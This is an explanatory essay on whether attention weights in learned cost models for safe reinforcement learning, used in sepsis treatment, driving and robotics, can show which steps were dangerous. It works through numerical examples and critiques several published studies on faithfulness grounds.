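# Can attention weights in learned cost models justify claims about what is dangerous?

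## Cost models, attention weights and three claims about danger

A cost model is a function, learned from data, that scores how unsafe a course of action is. Researchers use cost models to train other AI systems, such as software that drives a car, controls a robot or recommends drug doses, to do a task without causing certain kinds of harm. Many cost models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each moment in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1 and combines the moments in those proportions. The weights are easy to extract and plot, and the people who build these models often interpret them as measures of danger, taking the moment with the highest weight to be the one when safety was at stake. This interpretation treats several claims as one, although they need different kinds of evidence.

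### Reward under a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, on the consequences of its own actions. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and a sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. For an agent that recommends treatment in intensive care, one step might cover four hours. The state would be the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results over those hours, and the action would be the dose of each drug.

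Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost, and looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ κ.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and κ is the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that must not overheat, where a step has a high cost if it takes the temperature above a fixed maximum and little or no cost otherwise. Using a separate cost, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, keeps information about safety apart from information about the task, as *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) points out. It also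 means that nobody has to decide how many minutes of travel time a collision is worth.

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost even if some trajectories have very high costs. Suppose the limit κ is 1, and a policy incurs a cost of 0 on 99 out of 100 trajectories and a cost of 80 on the other. Its average cost is 0.8, which is within the limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint. The constraint becomes hard only when the limit equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise distinguishes a limit on expected cost from the stronger requirement that every step be safe.

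The formula also matters because it constrains total cost, so a cost model that gets the totals about right can work in training even if it assigns cost to the wrong steps. Some cost models do not calculate the total by adding up step costs. Liu and colleagues note that a transformer, a type of neural network built around attention, can score a whole trajectory in a way that does not break down into such a sum.

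### Costs that nobody can write down

Most safety requirements are harder to specify than a maximum temperature. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. No fixed penalty for time outside the lane will therefore be right, even though that time is easy to measure.

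In one medical study, researchers wrote a cost rule by hand and it failed. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, built the Constraint Transformer, a cost model for treating sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection). For comparison, they also wrote a rule that added a cost of 1 when a patient received more than 2,000 millilitres of intravenous fluid in four hours, and another 1 when the dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, exceeded 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. The agent they trained under this rule all but stopped using vasopressors. Its highest dose was 0.0011 micrograms, where 0.1 to 0.2 is typical. The rule also assigned the same cost to 3,000 millilitres as to 2,001, and it ignored how much each patient could tolerate.

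The alternative is to learn the cost from data, and the data come from three main sources.

One is expert demonstrations. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from records of people who are assumed to have done the task well and safely, and infers which limits they were respecting. Liu and colleagues explain it with an agent looking for the shortest path across a grid. The agent first finds a direct route. The expert never took that route, so the algorithm marks part of it as forbidden and the agent finds another, repeating until its path matches the expert's. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so most methods assume that the reward is already known. The method also needs some information about what unsafe behaviour would look like, which safe demonstrations do not contain. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints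 without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate it artificially. They use a learned model of the environment to produce behaviour close to the expert's that would have earned more reward, and treat the expert's decision not to do it as a sign that it was forbidden.

Another source is labels from a person or a monitoring system, which marks a trajectory, or a segment of one, as safe or unsafe. An unsafe label shows that something went wrong but not when. In an example from Low and colleagues, a trajectory is acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, so the violation happened somewhere from step 21 to step 40, and the algorithm has to work out how to divide the blame among those steps. Chirra and colleagues proved that their own method systematically misclassifies a safe step as unsafe whenever that step appears more often in segments labelled unsafe than in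 segments labelled safe. Only labels on single steps are guaranteed to remove this error. Low and colleagues say that their own step-by-step scores are surrogates that are useful for controlling an agent but do not recover the true hidden costs.

The last source is preferences. People compare two trajectories and pick the safer one. The usual statistical model, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns these choices into costs by setting the probability that trajectory 1 is picked to σ(C₂ − C₁), where C₁ and C₂ are the trajectories' total costs and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies this model to language models, with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmlessness. However, comparisons only rank trajectories, while the safety limit applies to their average cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based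 Constraint Inference*, argue that the standard model tends to underestimate this average when a few trajectories have extremely high costs, which is common because one collision often leads to further problems.

In all three cases, most of the evidence concerns whole trajectories or long stretches of them. If a cost model has identified the dangerous step, it has usually done so without anyone having marked that step.

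### How attention produces a weight

Attention is a way of combining information from many positions in a sequence into one result. For each position, the model computes two things from its internal description of that position: a key, which is a list of numbers used for matching, and a value, which is the content that the position has to offer. A query is another list of numbers, of the same length as the keys. The model multiplies the query with each key entry by entry and adds up the products. The closer the match, the higher the resulting score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that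 introduced the transformer, writes this for many queries at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps keys with many entries from producing very large scores.

Suppose a trajectory has three steps, with keys (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and a single query, (1, 1, 1, 1). The dot products of the keys with the query are 0, 2 and 4. Dividing by √4, the square root of the key length, gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives attention weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

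In a cost model such as the Constraint Transformer, the value at each step is a single number, the step cost cₜ, and the trajectory cost is C = Σ wₜcₜ, where wₜ is the attention weight. Suppose the three step costs are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The contributions wₜcₜ are then about 0.07, 0.10 and 0.07, and C is about 0.24. The third step has by far the highest weight, but it has the lowest step cost and adds slightly less to the total than either of the others. A plot of the weights alone would therefore emphasize the step that the model scored as safest.

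### Faithful and plausible explanations

People read attention weights as explanations for years before anyone seriously asked whether they should. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) describes it as common practice in language processing to rank the words of an input by attention weight and present the top ones as the reason for a prediction. Whether this is justified depends on the difference between a plausible explanation, which convinces people, and a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Earlier researchers had drawn this distinction, but many papers blurred it, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) called for keeping the two apart.

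An explanation can be faithful to a model but implausible to a clinician, or the reverse. Doctors order blood tests when they suspect something, and they test sicker patients more often, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes about its own data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, and found that those in a class for severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class. A cost model could pick up on this pattern and score a four-hour window as unsafe mainly because staff ordered many tests in it, whatever the results were. An explanation that highlighted the number of tests would then be faithful, though a clinician would probably find it absurd. If the explanation instead highlighted a fall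 in blood pressure in the same window, it would be plausible but false as an account of the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, because people act on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They also conclude that human approval cannot establish faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish it either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because highlighted words would indicate a correct answer, but the highlights would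 have nothing to do with how the model worked.

They apply the same standard to models whose designers call them interpretable by construction, and give attention as an example. A heat map of attention weights is a claim about which parts of the input mattered to the model, and that claim needs testing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would therefore rather measure how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs, than require it to be perfectly faithful.

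### Three claims about one step

Someone who points to a peak in the attention weights and calls it a safety-critical moment is making up to three claims:

- The weight claim: the model gave this step a high weight.
- The dependence claim: the model's predicted cost depends on this step.
- The danger claim: this step was in fact dangerous.

Anyone with access to the model can settle the weight claim by reading the weight. The dependence claim is about faithfulness, and settling it takes a perturbation test, in which an analyst changes or removes something and measures how the predicted cost moves. The danger claim is about the world. A step was dangerous if what happened next changed the chance of serious harm, and inspecting the model cannot establish that. Outcome data also need careful interpretation. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that links vasopressor doses above 1 microgram per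 kilogram per minute to a mortality of 90%. A patient on such a dose is plainly in danger, but it is much less clear that the dose causes the danger, because doctors give the highest doses to patients who are already failing.

Suppose a sepsis patient is stable on a steady 0.1 micrograms of vasopressor over three four-hour windows, with the attention weights from the example above, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The model gives each window a step cost of 0.3, so the trajectory cost is also 0.3. The weight claim holds for the third window. But if an analyst deletes that window and rescales the other two weights to sum to 1, the trajectory cost is still 0.3, so by this test the prediction does not depend on the window with two thirds of the weight.

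A different test could give a different answer. If the analyst replaces the third window with one in which the dose jumps to 0.9, and the model gives the new window a step cost of 0.9, the trajectory cost rises to 0.70. The dependence claim is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this is a general problem. One standard measure tests whether deleting the highlighted part of an input makes the prediction collapse, and another tests whether the highlighted part alone is enough to preserve the prediction. They prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the choice between such measures has to depend on what the explanation is for.

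In another version of this example, the team suspects internal bleeding in the third window and orders a batch of tests. The tests all come back normal, and the vasopressor dose stays the same. The model associates many tests with unsafe trajectories, so it gives this window a step cost of 0.9 and the other two 0.1 each. The trajectory cost is 0.64, and it drops to 0.1 when the analyst deletes the third window. The weight claim and the dependence claim are both true, and the attention weights describe what the model did reasonably well. But the danger claim is false, because nothing in that window put the patient at risk. If a hospital took the peak as a warning about treatment, it would look for a mistake when there was none.

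Attention weights can also make a dangerous window look safe. Suppose the dose had jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first window and come back down in the second. Fang and colleagues note that such sudden changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. With a weight of 0.09, the first window would be the palest on the heat map, and a reader who took pale to mean safe would miss the one window that needed attention.

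## Published systems that read danger from attention

Designers who put attention into a cost model usually have a reason to expect its weights to be highest at the moments that matter. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) explains that reason in detail. Its model learns a reward, the opposite of a cost, from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Most earlier models of this kind scored each step without regard to what came before it, then added up the scores with equal weight. Kim and colleagues reject both practices. Viewers see the events of a clip in order, so an early event can affect how they judge a later one. People are also highly sensitive to remarkable moments, a point the paper takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It also draws on an eye-tracking study of video-game players, who took longer to react and moved their eyes more often in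 states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

If a few moments determine how a viewer judges a clip, a model that can weight moments differently should predict judgments better by giving those moments more weight. With enough judgments to train on, the weights should end up on whatever the viewers were responding to. This argument seems stronger for judgments of safety than for judgments of taste, because a long trajectory can be harmless until one bad second. The weights also have an advantage over explanations that a separate tool computes afterwards, because they are part of the calculation that produces the score.

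This is a good argument for trying the design. Whether a trained model's weights actually fall on the critical moments has to be tested, and there is less published evidence on this than people's confident descriptions of the weights suggest.

### How a step gets its weight

The Preference Transformer works on segments of 100 steps, about three seconds of video. A transformer reads the segment from left to right and builds an internal description of each step that depends only on that step and the ones before it. A final attention layer turns each description into a query, a key and a value, and the value is a single number, the step reward rₜ. Each query produces its own set of weights over all the steps. The model averages these sets to get one weight per step:

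wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ softmax(qᵢ·k₁, …, qᵢ·k_H)ₜ

H is the number of steps, and qᵢ·kₜ is the dot product of the query from step i with the key from step t. A segment's score is Σ wₜrₜ. The model puts the two segments' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which one the person chose, and training adjusts all the model's parameters together to make those predictions match the person's choices.

Suppose a segment has three steps, whose queries produce the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Averaged across the queries, the steps' weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the step rewards are 1, 0.5 and 2, the segment scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. In a real segment of 100 steps, the average weight is 0.01, so even a "spike" may be a small number.

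The reward of a step depends only on the past, but its weight depends on the whole segment, including what happens later. The same stumble can get a different weight depending on whether the robot recovers. That fits the theory, since the viewer also judges the clip after seeing all of it. But it makes the weights less suited to live warnings, because the current step's weight may change as the next few seconds are added.

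### Matching spikes to events

Kim and colleagues plot the attention weights and the step rewards over two segments from a task in which a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, has to reach a goal in a maze. In the successful segment, the weight spikes when the ant turns right towards the goal. In the failed one, it spikes when the ant flips over while struggling to get out of a corner. Further videos show the weight as a band of colour around the frame, brighter where the weight is higher. Kim and colleagues conclude from these examples that the attention layer can capture the events that were critical to the human decision.

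One spike occurs as the ant gets close to the goal and the other when it flips, but the height of the attention weight doesn't distinguish the good event from the bad one. The reward curve does, because it rises near the goal and falls at the flip. So even if the weights work exactly as Kim and colleagues hope, they show only which moments mattered to the verdict, and calling a spike in such a model "danger" requires a second curve.

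Kim and colleagues supplied the preference labels themselves, following written instructions to mark down an ant that was falling, hovering or moving away from the goal. This counts partly in the model's favour, because the labels recorded only which clip they preferred, yet the weight still rose at a kind of event that the instructions named. But they also decided which events counted as critical while looking at the curve and the video, and a three-second clip of a robot in a maze contains plenty of candidates. Two segments are too few to show how often the weight spikes at nothing in particular, or how often the ant flips without a spike.

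The same paper contains the ingredients of a better test. Besides the human labels, Kim and colleagues trained the model on labels from a script that always preferred the segment with the higher plain sum of rewards. In that setting every step counts equally by construction, so anyone reading the weights as importance would want them to be roughly flat. A model that still produced dramatic spikes would be producing them for reasons unrelated to what the labeller cared about. Kim and colleagues report how well the resulting agents performed, and they note that the model did well even though its labels came from an equal-weight sum. They do not show its weights. (The test would not be perfect, since uneven weights can fit equal-weight labels if the step rewards compensate.)

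Readers easily take the Preference Transformer's strong performance as support for its attention weights. On the four maze tasks, agents trained with its rewards averaged 49.4 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Agents trained with a simpler model that ignored history averaged 20.2, those trained with an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, averaged 24.3, and those trained with the benchmark's own reward averaged 58.8. The advantage was much smaller in robot manipulation, where the three learned rewards gave success rates of 74.7%, 72.8% and 68.7%.

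However, the agents never used the weights wₜ. After training the reward model, Kim and colleagues labelled each step with rₜ alone, and they list using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work. The benchmark scores therefore measure whether the step rewards are useful. The weights may have helped the model learn better step rewards, but the comparison cannot show this, because the two rival models differ from the Preference Transformer in network type as well as in using equal weights. A transformer of the same size with the weights fixed at 1/H would have separated the two effects.

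### The same design in intensive care

The Constraint Transformer uses this form of weighted sum for patients with sepsis. Fang and colleagues note that doctors choose treatment in light of the patient's history, which a cost based only on the current four hours cannot reflect. Such a cost would score a vasopressor dose the same whether the patient had been on it since yesterday or had just jumped to it from nothing. They therefore apply causal attention to the trajectory, which lets each step draw on earlier steps but not on later ones. A last layer, which they call non-Markovian because it looks beyond the current state, weights the step costs and adds them up to give the trajectory cost. They say this layer is meant to capture critical states, so reading its weights as markers of danger is part of the stated design.

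Fang and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and divided the records into four-hour windows. The records show what doctors did but not what they avoided. To supply the missing examples, Fang and colleagues trained a generative world model, a network that continues a patient's trajectory by predicting further states and treatments, and used it to produce trajectories they call "violating". The cost model learns to assign low cost to the doctors' trajectories and high cost to the generated ones.

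The label "violating" applies to a whole generated trajectory, and no real patient came to harm in one. (How well such data can stand in for danger is a question about the cost model's accuracy.) A window therefore gets a high weight if emphasising it helps to tell the two kinds of trajectory apart. A reckless dose would help, but so would any quirk of the generator, such as blood pressures that vary a little too smoothly in the opening windows.

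Fang and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the model captures unsafe states. In their plots, its cost rises with mortality and as patients' vital signs move away from normal. A cost model should pass both checks, but they test its costs rather than its attention weights. A model that weighted every step equally could produce the same curves if its step costs followed the severity of the illness, since very ill patients die more often whatever anyone does in a particular window.

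The experiment that comes closest to testing the weights is an ablation. Fang and colleagues removed the attention layer and measured how good the resulting treatment policy was. They could not try the policy on patients, so they calculated a score, ω, from existing records. The score is based on the difference between the dose the policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave. If the policy is good, patients whose doses were close to its recommendations should survive more often, and ω is higher the more clearly this holds. With the attention layer, ω was 57.15 for intravenous fluid, 65.20 for vasopressors and 60.00 for the two together. Without it, the scores were 56.70, 62.50 and 59.10.

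All three scores fell, by 0.45, 2.70 and 0.90 points. The vasopressor result may well be a real improvement, but repeated training runs of the same model also differ from each other, so a drop of 0.45 is weak evidence. The score itself is also a problem, because doctors may depart furthest from any standard recommendation with patients who are already dying. Agreement with the policy would then correlate with survival even if following the policy helped nobody.

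Even if the whole improvement is real, it shows only that a cost model with an attention layer trains a better policy than one without. An extra layer can help for many reasons, including more flexibility in how the model combines windows, and the ablation doesn't test which windows received the weight. In an appendix, Fang and colleagues also examine how removing attention changes the relationship between the cost and SOFA, a standard score for the severity of organ failure, but this too tests the cost rather than the attention weights.

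The agent trained under the hand-written rule had almost stopped using vasopressors. Under the learned cost, the highest dose was 0.11 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a hundred times as much and within the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2. The learned cost therefore avoided a serious failure of the hand-written one. The policy is still cautious, since it leaves nine tenths of the typical range unused, and the patients who need the upper part of that range are generally the sickest.

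To support the claim about critical states, one would plot the attention weights for individual patients, delete the windows with the highest weights, and check whether the predicted cost changed more than after deleting the same number of random windows. Fang and colleagues (2024) did none of this. A hospital that used the Constraint Transformer's weights to find dangerous moments would be relying on the layer's intended purpose, plots of a different quantity, and a modest gain in a policy score.

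### A score with a label for the violating step

In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used simulated worlds where a program could check the rules, so they knew which step was dangerous, which the sepsis data don't record. They wrote more than 200 constraints in English, such as "Do not cross lava more than five times", for an agent that collects objects on a grid and a robot that drives to a target. Many of the constraints depend on history. For instance, stepping on grass may be allowed until the agent has touched lava, and forbidden afterwards.

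Their system, TTCT (for Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator), turns the written rule and the trajectory so far into lists of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. High similarity means that the trajectory breaks the rule. The attention score of step t is

eₜ = sigmoid(simₜ),

where simₜ is the similarity between the rule and the trajectory up to step t, and sigmoid is the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. These scores do not have to add up to 1, as softmax weights do. A trajectory can have ten high scores or none.

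What sets TTCT apart is that one part of its training objective addresses single steps. Each training trajectory ends at step T, where the agent first breaks the rule. The model applies softmax to the similarities within the trajectory, which gives a share pₜ for each step, and training minimises

−(1/T) [ log p_T + Σ log(1 − pₜ) ],

with the sum running over all the steps before T. In a trajectory of three steps with equal similarities, each share is 1/3 and the loss is 0.64. If the similarity of the last step rises by 2, its share becomes 0.79, the other two fall to 0.11 each, and the loss drops to 0.15. Training thus raises the score at the step where the violation happens and lowers it everywhere else.

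A peak in this score has a definite meaning that a peak in the Constraint Transformer's weights lacks, because someone specified what the score should respond to and supplied examples with the right step marked. An auditor could check whether the score finds violations by comparing it with correct answers.

Dong and colleagues also give the score a broader meaning, writing that it quantifies how much each state and action influences the violation, but the training objective works against that interpretation. Suppose the agent must not step on grass after touching lava, and it touches lava at step 7 and steps on grass at step 16. Touching the lava made the grass forbidden, so any account of influence should include step 7. But because step 7 comes before the violation, the loss pushes its score down along with those of the uneventful steps around it. The score is therefore trained to mark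 when the rule is broken rather than to measure what led to the violation.

A separate part of the system spreads the blame over earlier steps. It multiplies the model's description of each step by eₜ, adds the description of the rule, and passes the result through a small network that outputs a step cost. Training requires the costs of all the steps before the violation to add up to a total, which another small network predicts from the text of the rule alone. No one observes the total or the step costs, so the data do not determine how the total should be divided among the steps.

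Dong and colleagues examine the division in a case study of three trajectories, one for each type of rule. For the rule about lava and grass, the costs are relatively high at steps 7 to 9, when the agent is on the lava. This is encouraging, because the trigger gets a cost even though the loss keeps its attention score low. For a rule that allows eight contacts with lava, the cost is highest at the eighth, the last one allowed.

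The remaining example is harder to interpret. The agent has 20 health points, lava takes away 3, grass takes away 2 and water restores 1. The model assigns more cost to the lava at steps 13 and 14 than to the grass at steps 3 to 5, and Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising that lava is more dangerous. They also report that the model's costs rise as the agent gets closer to running out of points. The lava comes after the grass, so either the greater danger of lava or the agent's dwindling health would produce the difference. Swapping the lava and the grass in the same trajectory would have shown which was responsible.

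All three pictures show step costs rather than attention scores, so the case study does not show whether eₜ behaves as an alarm, a measure of influence or something in between.

TTCT's headline accuracy figures measure how well it detects whether a whole trajectory breaks a given rule. Its recall was 0.98, so it caught 98% of real violations, and its precision was 0.81, so about one in five of its alarms was false. Dong and colleagues obtained these figures with the alarm threshold at its best value on the evaluation curve. The results are good, but a model could score just as well without identifying which earlier steps led to a violation.

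Agents trained with the predicted costs broke fewer rules. With one standard training algorithm on the grid task, 28% of trajectories had a violation, compared with 61% when the agent learned from the true cost. The learned cost did better because it gives the agent some warning before a violation, while the true cost arrives only at the violation, when the episode ends. Removing the component that assigns costs to earlier steps raised the violation rate in five of the six combinations of task and algorithm, including from 28% to 56% in the grid-task example above. In the sixth, the rate fell slightly, from 48% to 43%, but the agent collected much less reward. Because the ablation removes the attention score and the step costs together, it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from attention.

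### Attention as a guide for the reward

The experiment that tests attention weights most severely uses them in training. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) addresses the same problem as Kim and colleagues, which is that a preference between two trajectories does not show which steps led to it, and many different step rewards would explain the same choices. Verma and Metcalf also believe that people attend to only a few moments, but they take their attention weights from a different source. They train a transformer as a world model to predict the next state, and record its attention weight on each earlier step. They reason that the steps that best predict the future summarise what happened, and that a human judge would probably have noticed them too.

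They then use these weights to guide the training of the reward model, a separate network. If the reward model gives a trajectory a total reward G, and the world model's attention to step t is αₜ, the target reward for that step is αₜG. With a total of 10 and attention of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the targets are 1, 2, 6 and 1. The reward model is trained both to agree with the preferences and to stay close to these targets, and a constant λ sets the importance of staying close to the targets.

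Using the targets as a nudge raised the average normalised success rate on a set of robot-arm tasks from 0.56 to 0.66, and the normalised reward on a set of walking and running tasks from 0.48 to 0.59. These gains are for simulated preferences, because the labels came from a program. Verma and Metcalf ran a control that the other studies lack. They replaced the attention weights with equal weights, so that every step got the same target, and most of the benefit disappeared. This is the best evidence in this group of papers that attention weights contain usable information about which steps matter to a task.

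The information in the weights is coarse. In another variant, Verma and Metcalf rescaled the weights of each trajectory to run from 0 to 1 and applied softmax, which they describe as a way to amplify them. This always makes the largest weight exactly e (about 2.7) times the smallest. Performance stayed about the same. The rescaling preserves the steps' ranking by weight but not the relative sizes of the weights, so the gain does not seem to depend on how tall a peak is, even though height is the most visible feature of a heat map.

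Finally, Verma and Metcalf set λ very high, so the reward model had to match the attention-based targets and the preferences had almost no influence. The reward model then learned nothing relevant to the preferences, and the agent learned nothing useful from it. They conclude that the targets indicate which states are salient but are not specific to the task.

This failure has limited significance because the targets could not have succeeded alone. They are fractions of the reward model's own total, so a model that assigns zero to every step meets them perfectly, and a model whose total is −10 meets them as easily as one whose total is +10. The attention weights don't indicate whether a salient step was good or bad, so that information has to come from the preferences. The experiment shows in training the same problem as the ant's two spikes. Attention can help to decide where a reward or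 a cost should go once something else has established that there is one.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Verma and Metcalf show the world model attending to the point from which the character jumps towards a rope, which looks like a reasonable summary of the jump. But they acknowledge that their method assumes the states that are important to the world model are also important to a person, and that different people may care about different states. The launch point is important for predicting where the character will land, but whether the jump was dangerous depends on what lies below.

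### Attention to vehicles, measurements and obstacles

In driving, the weights usually fall on objects in the scene, so the claim becomes that the model attends to the vehicle that could cause a crash. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim about a planner that generates a set of possible paths and chooses among them. An ordinary planner of this type gives each path τ a reward r(τ) for resembling what a human driver did. This one adds a constraint value c(τ) between 0 and 1, where 1 means safe, and chooses each path with probability proportional to c(τ) · exp(r(τ)). If one path has a reward of 2 and a constraint value of 0.1, and another has a reward of 1 and a constraint value of 0.9, the planner chooses the first path 23% of the time, compared with 73% on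 reward alone.

The constraint network learns from labels on whole paths. Paths that lead to a collision, leave the road or get stuck without good reason are labeled 0, the path closest to the human driver's is labeled 1, and the rest are unlabeled. With the collision constraint, the share of scenarios ending in a collision fell from 29.6% to 22.9% on an intersection dataset. With all three constraints, it fell from 36.9% to 27.1% on a highway dataset.

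Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention. They show snapshots of a scenario from each dataset, with circles around the two objects with the highest attention weights. Without constraints, the planner gives the most weight to pieces of road or irrelevant vehicles, and the car crashes. With constraints, it gives the most weight to what the researchers call the causal agents, those with the greatest effect on the outcome, and the car gets through. They take this to demonstrate that learning constraints improves the model's attention.

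The pictures compare a crash with a success, so a viewer who knows how each scene ends can easily say which vehicle mattered and judge the attention accordingly. Showing only two objects sharpens the contrast, because a vehicle ranked third, perhaps just behind the second, looks the same as one that received little or no attention. The constraint network also has no attention layer. It is a plain network with two hidden layers that receives a summary of the scene from the encoder used by the rest of the planner. The weights in the pictures therefore come from an earlier stage, where a high weight might affect the constraint value, the reward or the choice of possible destinations.

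This system represents a scene as a list of separate objects, so a direct test would be simple. One could remove the supposed causal vehicle from the list, change nothing else, and check whether the constraint value of the colliding path went up. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues report no such test. Their collision rates are evidence that the constraint is useful, but the attention-based explanation remains a hypothesis that fits a few scenes.

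*Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim. It describes the links between states, rewards, costs and actions as causal dependencies that the attention weights essentially capture. Its transformer predicts the next state, reward, cost and action from the preceding ones. Lin and colleagues write the cost by hand, penalizing collisions, leaving the road and speeding, so their model does not have to discover what danger is.

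A network trained on recorded driving can predict well without learning what causes what. Drivers brake hard when they see a crash coming, so hard braking predicts a collision cost, and a transformer could reasonably attend to it. Someone who read that attention weight as causal would conclude that braking is dangerous. Lin and colleagues warn that recordings from drivers of mixed quality contain spurious correlations between actions and states, and they add a second training objective to counteract them. This may well improve the car's behaviour, but it does not ensure that each remaining attention weight reflects a causal effect.

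Similar readings have continued in 2026 in systems that are not strictly cost models. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among four treatment strategies using 30 numbers, including blood pressure, lactate and earlier treatment. An attention module processes these numbers before the agent decides, and the paper describes the module as a way to capture the most important features for the agent. The weights cover measurements at a single time, and "important" means important for choosing a treatment. A high weight on lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, could mean that the agent uses it to recognise patients who are doing well.

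*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a safety system for robots whose policy turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. It reports that a single attention head, one of many attention calculations that run in parallel in the policy, reliably locates the object the robot is reaching for. A safety filter identifies that object from the head 20 times a second, treats everything else it tracks as an obstacle, and corrects the robot's movements to avoid collisions. A high weight here marks the one object the robot is allowed to touch, whereas in the driving pictures it marks the thing to avoid.

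This reading is easier to check than the others, because anyone can see which object the robot grasps. It also has immediate consequences, because the filter acts directly on the attention weights, whereas Kim and colleagues discarded theirs before training an agent. *Your Model Already Knows* hypothesizes that a weaker policy would produce diffuse or erratic attention under noise. If the attention settled on a knife next to the cup that the robot was supposed to pick up, the filter would keep the robot's hand away from the cup and leave its path to the knife clear.

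## What the mathematics allows a weight to mean

Most of the systems above leave readers to infer from a picture what a high weight does to the score. Where the score is a weighted sum, C = Σ wₜcₜ, much of the answer follows from algebra. Take a sepsis patient over four windows, with a trajectory cost of 0.31:

| Window | Weight wₜ | Step cost cₜ | Contribution wₜcₜ | Trajectory cost without this window |
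|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.1625 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.3375 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the trajectory cost after an analyst deletes one window and rescales the other weights so they add up to 1, without changing the step costs.

Window 1 has half the attention weight, so it would dominate a heat map. Window 2 contributes 0.18 of the predicted cost of 0.31, more than the other three windows together, and deleting it cuts the predicted cost nearly in half. Deleting window 1 raises the predicted cost from 0.31 to 0.52, so the window with the most attention was lowering the prediction.

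### The effect of deleting a window

Deleting window k takes wₖcₖ out of the sum, and rescaling divides what is left by 1 − wₖ. The new cost is (C − wₖcₖ) / (1 − wₖ). Subtracting C gives the change:

change in C = wₖ / (1 − wₖ) × (C − cₖ)

The weight determines only the first factor, which is always positive, so the direction of the change depends on whether the window's step cost is above or below C, the weighted average. If the step cost equals C, deleting the window has no effect at any weight. This is why deleting a window with two thirds of the weight changed nothing in the earlier example, where every step cost was 0.3. A reader who sees only the weights therefore cannot tell whether a peak raised or lowered the predicted cost. Nor can a reader tell from the contributions, since windows 3 and 4 both contribute 0.04, but deleting window 3 raises the cost and deleting window 4 lowers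 it.

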